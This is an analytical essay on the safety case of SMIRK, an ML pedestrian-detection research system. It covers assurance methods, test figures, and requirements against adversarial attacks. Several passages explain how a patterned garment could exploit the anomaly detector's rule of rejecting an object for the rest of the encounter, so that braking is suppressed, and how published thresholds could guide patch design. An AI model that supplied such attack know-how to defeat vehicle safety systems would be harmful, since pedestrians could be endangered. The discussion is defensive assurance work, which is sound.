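Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and produces 34 documents and other artefacts. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
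|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector corrected this, but it made missed pedestrians about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but whether it meets the one for runs of five images depends on which limit applies. Under the written requirement, 99% of runs must have no more than one miss, and the complete system falls short of that.

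The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying, because 92% of the 2,762 additional misses that the anomaly detector caused involved the construction worker. The detector had been trained on images of three people in casual or business clothes, so it may have treated work clothes as anomalous. If so, ordinary work clothes can cause the same failure that an attacker would try to cause.

SMIRK also makes such an attack easier by ignoring an object for the rest of the encounter once the anomaly detector has rejected it. Suppose a pattern on a jacket causes rejection in half of all images. SMIRK normally brakes on the first image after the time to collision falls below four seconds, so the pattern would prevent braking in half of encounters by causing that image to be rejected. Without the rule, the pattern would have to work on every later image too, and the chance of it working on ten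 in a row would be about 0.1% if the images were independent. There seems to be no published test of this attack on SMIRK.

In the simulated driving tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. None of the scenarios included an attack, which is consistent with the decision to leave security out of the safety case.

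Some of SMIRK's development choices would help against poisoning anyway. Borg and colleagues trained the network from scratch, so it can't have inherited a backdoor from pretrained weights. Scripts generated all the images, so a second team could regenerate them and compare the two sets. But the training software, YOLOv5, came from Ultralytics, and in 2024 an attacker compromised another of that developer's packages. The safety case has no claim about the integrity of its training software, so a similar compromise of YOLOv5 would not contradict any of the case's claims.

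### AMLAS and its successors

AMLAS requires developers to justify their data in terms of four properties, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) lists as relevance to the operating conditions, accuracy, balance and completeness. A poisoned dataset can have all four. A hundred altered images in a million hardly affect balance or completeness, and the lane-detection attack, which uses images that change when shrunk, leaves the labels looking correct.

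Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They keep the four properties but replace fixed datasets with training and test plans that developers write. In their example, a delivery vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. None of the requirements mentions an attacker who moves the obstacle or feeds the vehicle false distances.

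*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides robustness into resistance to adversarial attacks and resistance to natural variation such as sensor noise. A team can either show that its detector withstands the adversarial conditions specified for its use or argue that such attacks are not relevant. People with expertise in safety, AI and the application must approve that argument. Security expertise is not required, although a security engineer is the person most likely to know whether the attack is realistic.

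Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, offers a more general solution. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that it adds "defeaters" to a safety case. These are counterarguments that developers must either answer or explicitly accept as remaining risk. One defeater for SMIRK's claim about missed pedestrians would be that someone could wear a pattern that triggers the anomaly detector. The approach works only if somebody thinks of the counterargument, which a security engineer would be well placed to do.

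Chen and colleagues also point out that AMLAS concentrates on development. It supports monitoring after deployment but doesn't fully cover systems that keep learning or adapting. Even when a model never changes, a new attack method can invalidate evidence that was sound when the developers collected it.

### An illustrative set of requirements

The following requirements are for an imagined road-going version of SMIRK. They are an illustration, the figures are assumptions, and no standard prescribes them.

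1. Threat model: the attacker has copies of the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector, and can put one printed pattern, no larger than A4, on a pedestrian's clothing or bag. The attacker can't alter the car, its software or its radar signals.
2. Robustness: when a pedestrian carries such a pattern, the car fails to brake in time in at most 10% of the approaches in which it would otherwise have done so. The limits for ordinary pedestrians still apply.
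3. Data integrity: every image, label and software package has a recorded hash, which the developers check before training. Inspectors examine a random sample of images in the form in which the network receives them.
4. Monitoring: if the anomaly detector rejects an image while the radar reports an imminent collision, the car warns the driver and brakes gently. The rejection applies to that image only, and the car stores the image for analysis.
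5. Reassessment: the manufacturer reviews the evidence whenever a relevant new attack appears, within a fixed time.

The threat model includes the physical scene because the pattern is there. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) criticised earlier attacker models for concentrating on networks or individual sensors, and added attacks on the scene and on the fusion of sensor data. Radar jamming is outside this threat model, so the security team has to analyse it separately, and the safety case should name the person responsible.

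To test robustness, independent testers could design five patterns against the finished system and drive the car towards a dummy wearing each one 29 times. The car passes if it brakes in time on every run. As in the coverage tests for runtime detectors, 29 independent successes show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the 10% limit. Allowing one failure per pattern would require 46 runs per pattern. The result covers only these five patterns, so the skill of the testers matters more than the number of runs. It is unclear whether any current car would pass, because Cao and colleagues tested a detector alone and did not test braking.

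SMIRK operates only in clear weather with the sun overhead, but a real car would need further tests in poor light. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports an experiment that combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare. The ensemble's networks disagreed strongly during most of the approach, and the system gave no reliable result within the distance needed for safe driving.

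The monitoring requirement reverses SMIRK's current rule, under which a rejection means no braking. It will cause more ghost braking, though gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react. The car also needs a rule for when the driver and the software respond differently. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated several safety mechanisms during attacks and found that timely action by drivers and automatic systems was important, but that conflicts between interventions need to be resolved.

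The manufacturer could base reassessment on the four levels in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), which describe how close an attack has come to real traffic. The responses and deadlines in the table are again assumptions.

| Where the attack works | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| On the same type of algorithm, in a task unrelated to driving | Record it and check whether it could apply | 90 days |
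| On the same type of algorithm, in a driving task | Try it on the car's own detector | 30 days |
| On a test rig, or on a car under safe conditions | Repeat the tests with the dummy and update the TARA | 14 days |
| On a vehicle in use on the road | Decide whether to restrict the function, and start work on a fix | 1 day |

An attack can appear at any of these levels without first appearing at a lower one, so the manufacturer can't count on an early warning. The manufacturer should also reassess after an accident in which the detector missed someone for no apparent reason.

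### Where safety and security conflict

Suppose a new adversarial patch defeats the car's detector, and the developers retrain it within a week. The security team wants to send out the update immediately, but the safety team wants to repeat its tests first, because retraining may have made the detector worse at recognising ordinary pedestrians. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) lists the work that follows every over-the-air update: revalidating the system, looking for new errors, requalifying the compiler and regenerating the evidence. The paper treats this work as a recurring cost of certification.

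A rough calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Assume the update cuts misses under attack from 60% to 20%, but has a 10% chance of containing an undiscovered error that adds two percentage points to the ordinary miss rate. The expected increase in ordinary misses is then 0.2 points. If $q$ is the share of encounters that involve the attack, immediate release reduces the expected number of misses only if

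$$0.40q>0.002(1-q)$$

This means $q$ has to exceed about 0.5%, or one encounter in 200. If a method has been published but nobody is using it, $q$ is far below that, so the manufacturer should finish its tests. If someone has handed out thousands of patterned T-shirts in one town, an immediate update for cars there may be justified.

Faster testing reduces the conflict. At SMIRK's median speed of 22 milliseconds per image, rerunning the network on all 208,884 verification images would take about 77 minutes. Track tests and an independent review take much longer, so the manufacturer could agree in advance with its assessor which of them must be finished before an urgent update is released and which can follow.

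Openness is another source of conflict. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's model, data and safety case so that others could check them. Anyone can look up the confidence threshold of 0.448 and the anomaly threshold of 0.004, and design a pattern to get past them. This is harmless for a research system that runs only in a simulator. A car manufacturer could show the same details to an assessor confidentially, but outside researchers would then find it harder to spot mistakes such as the two different limits for runs of five images.
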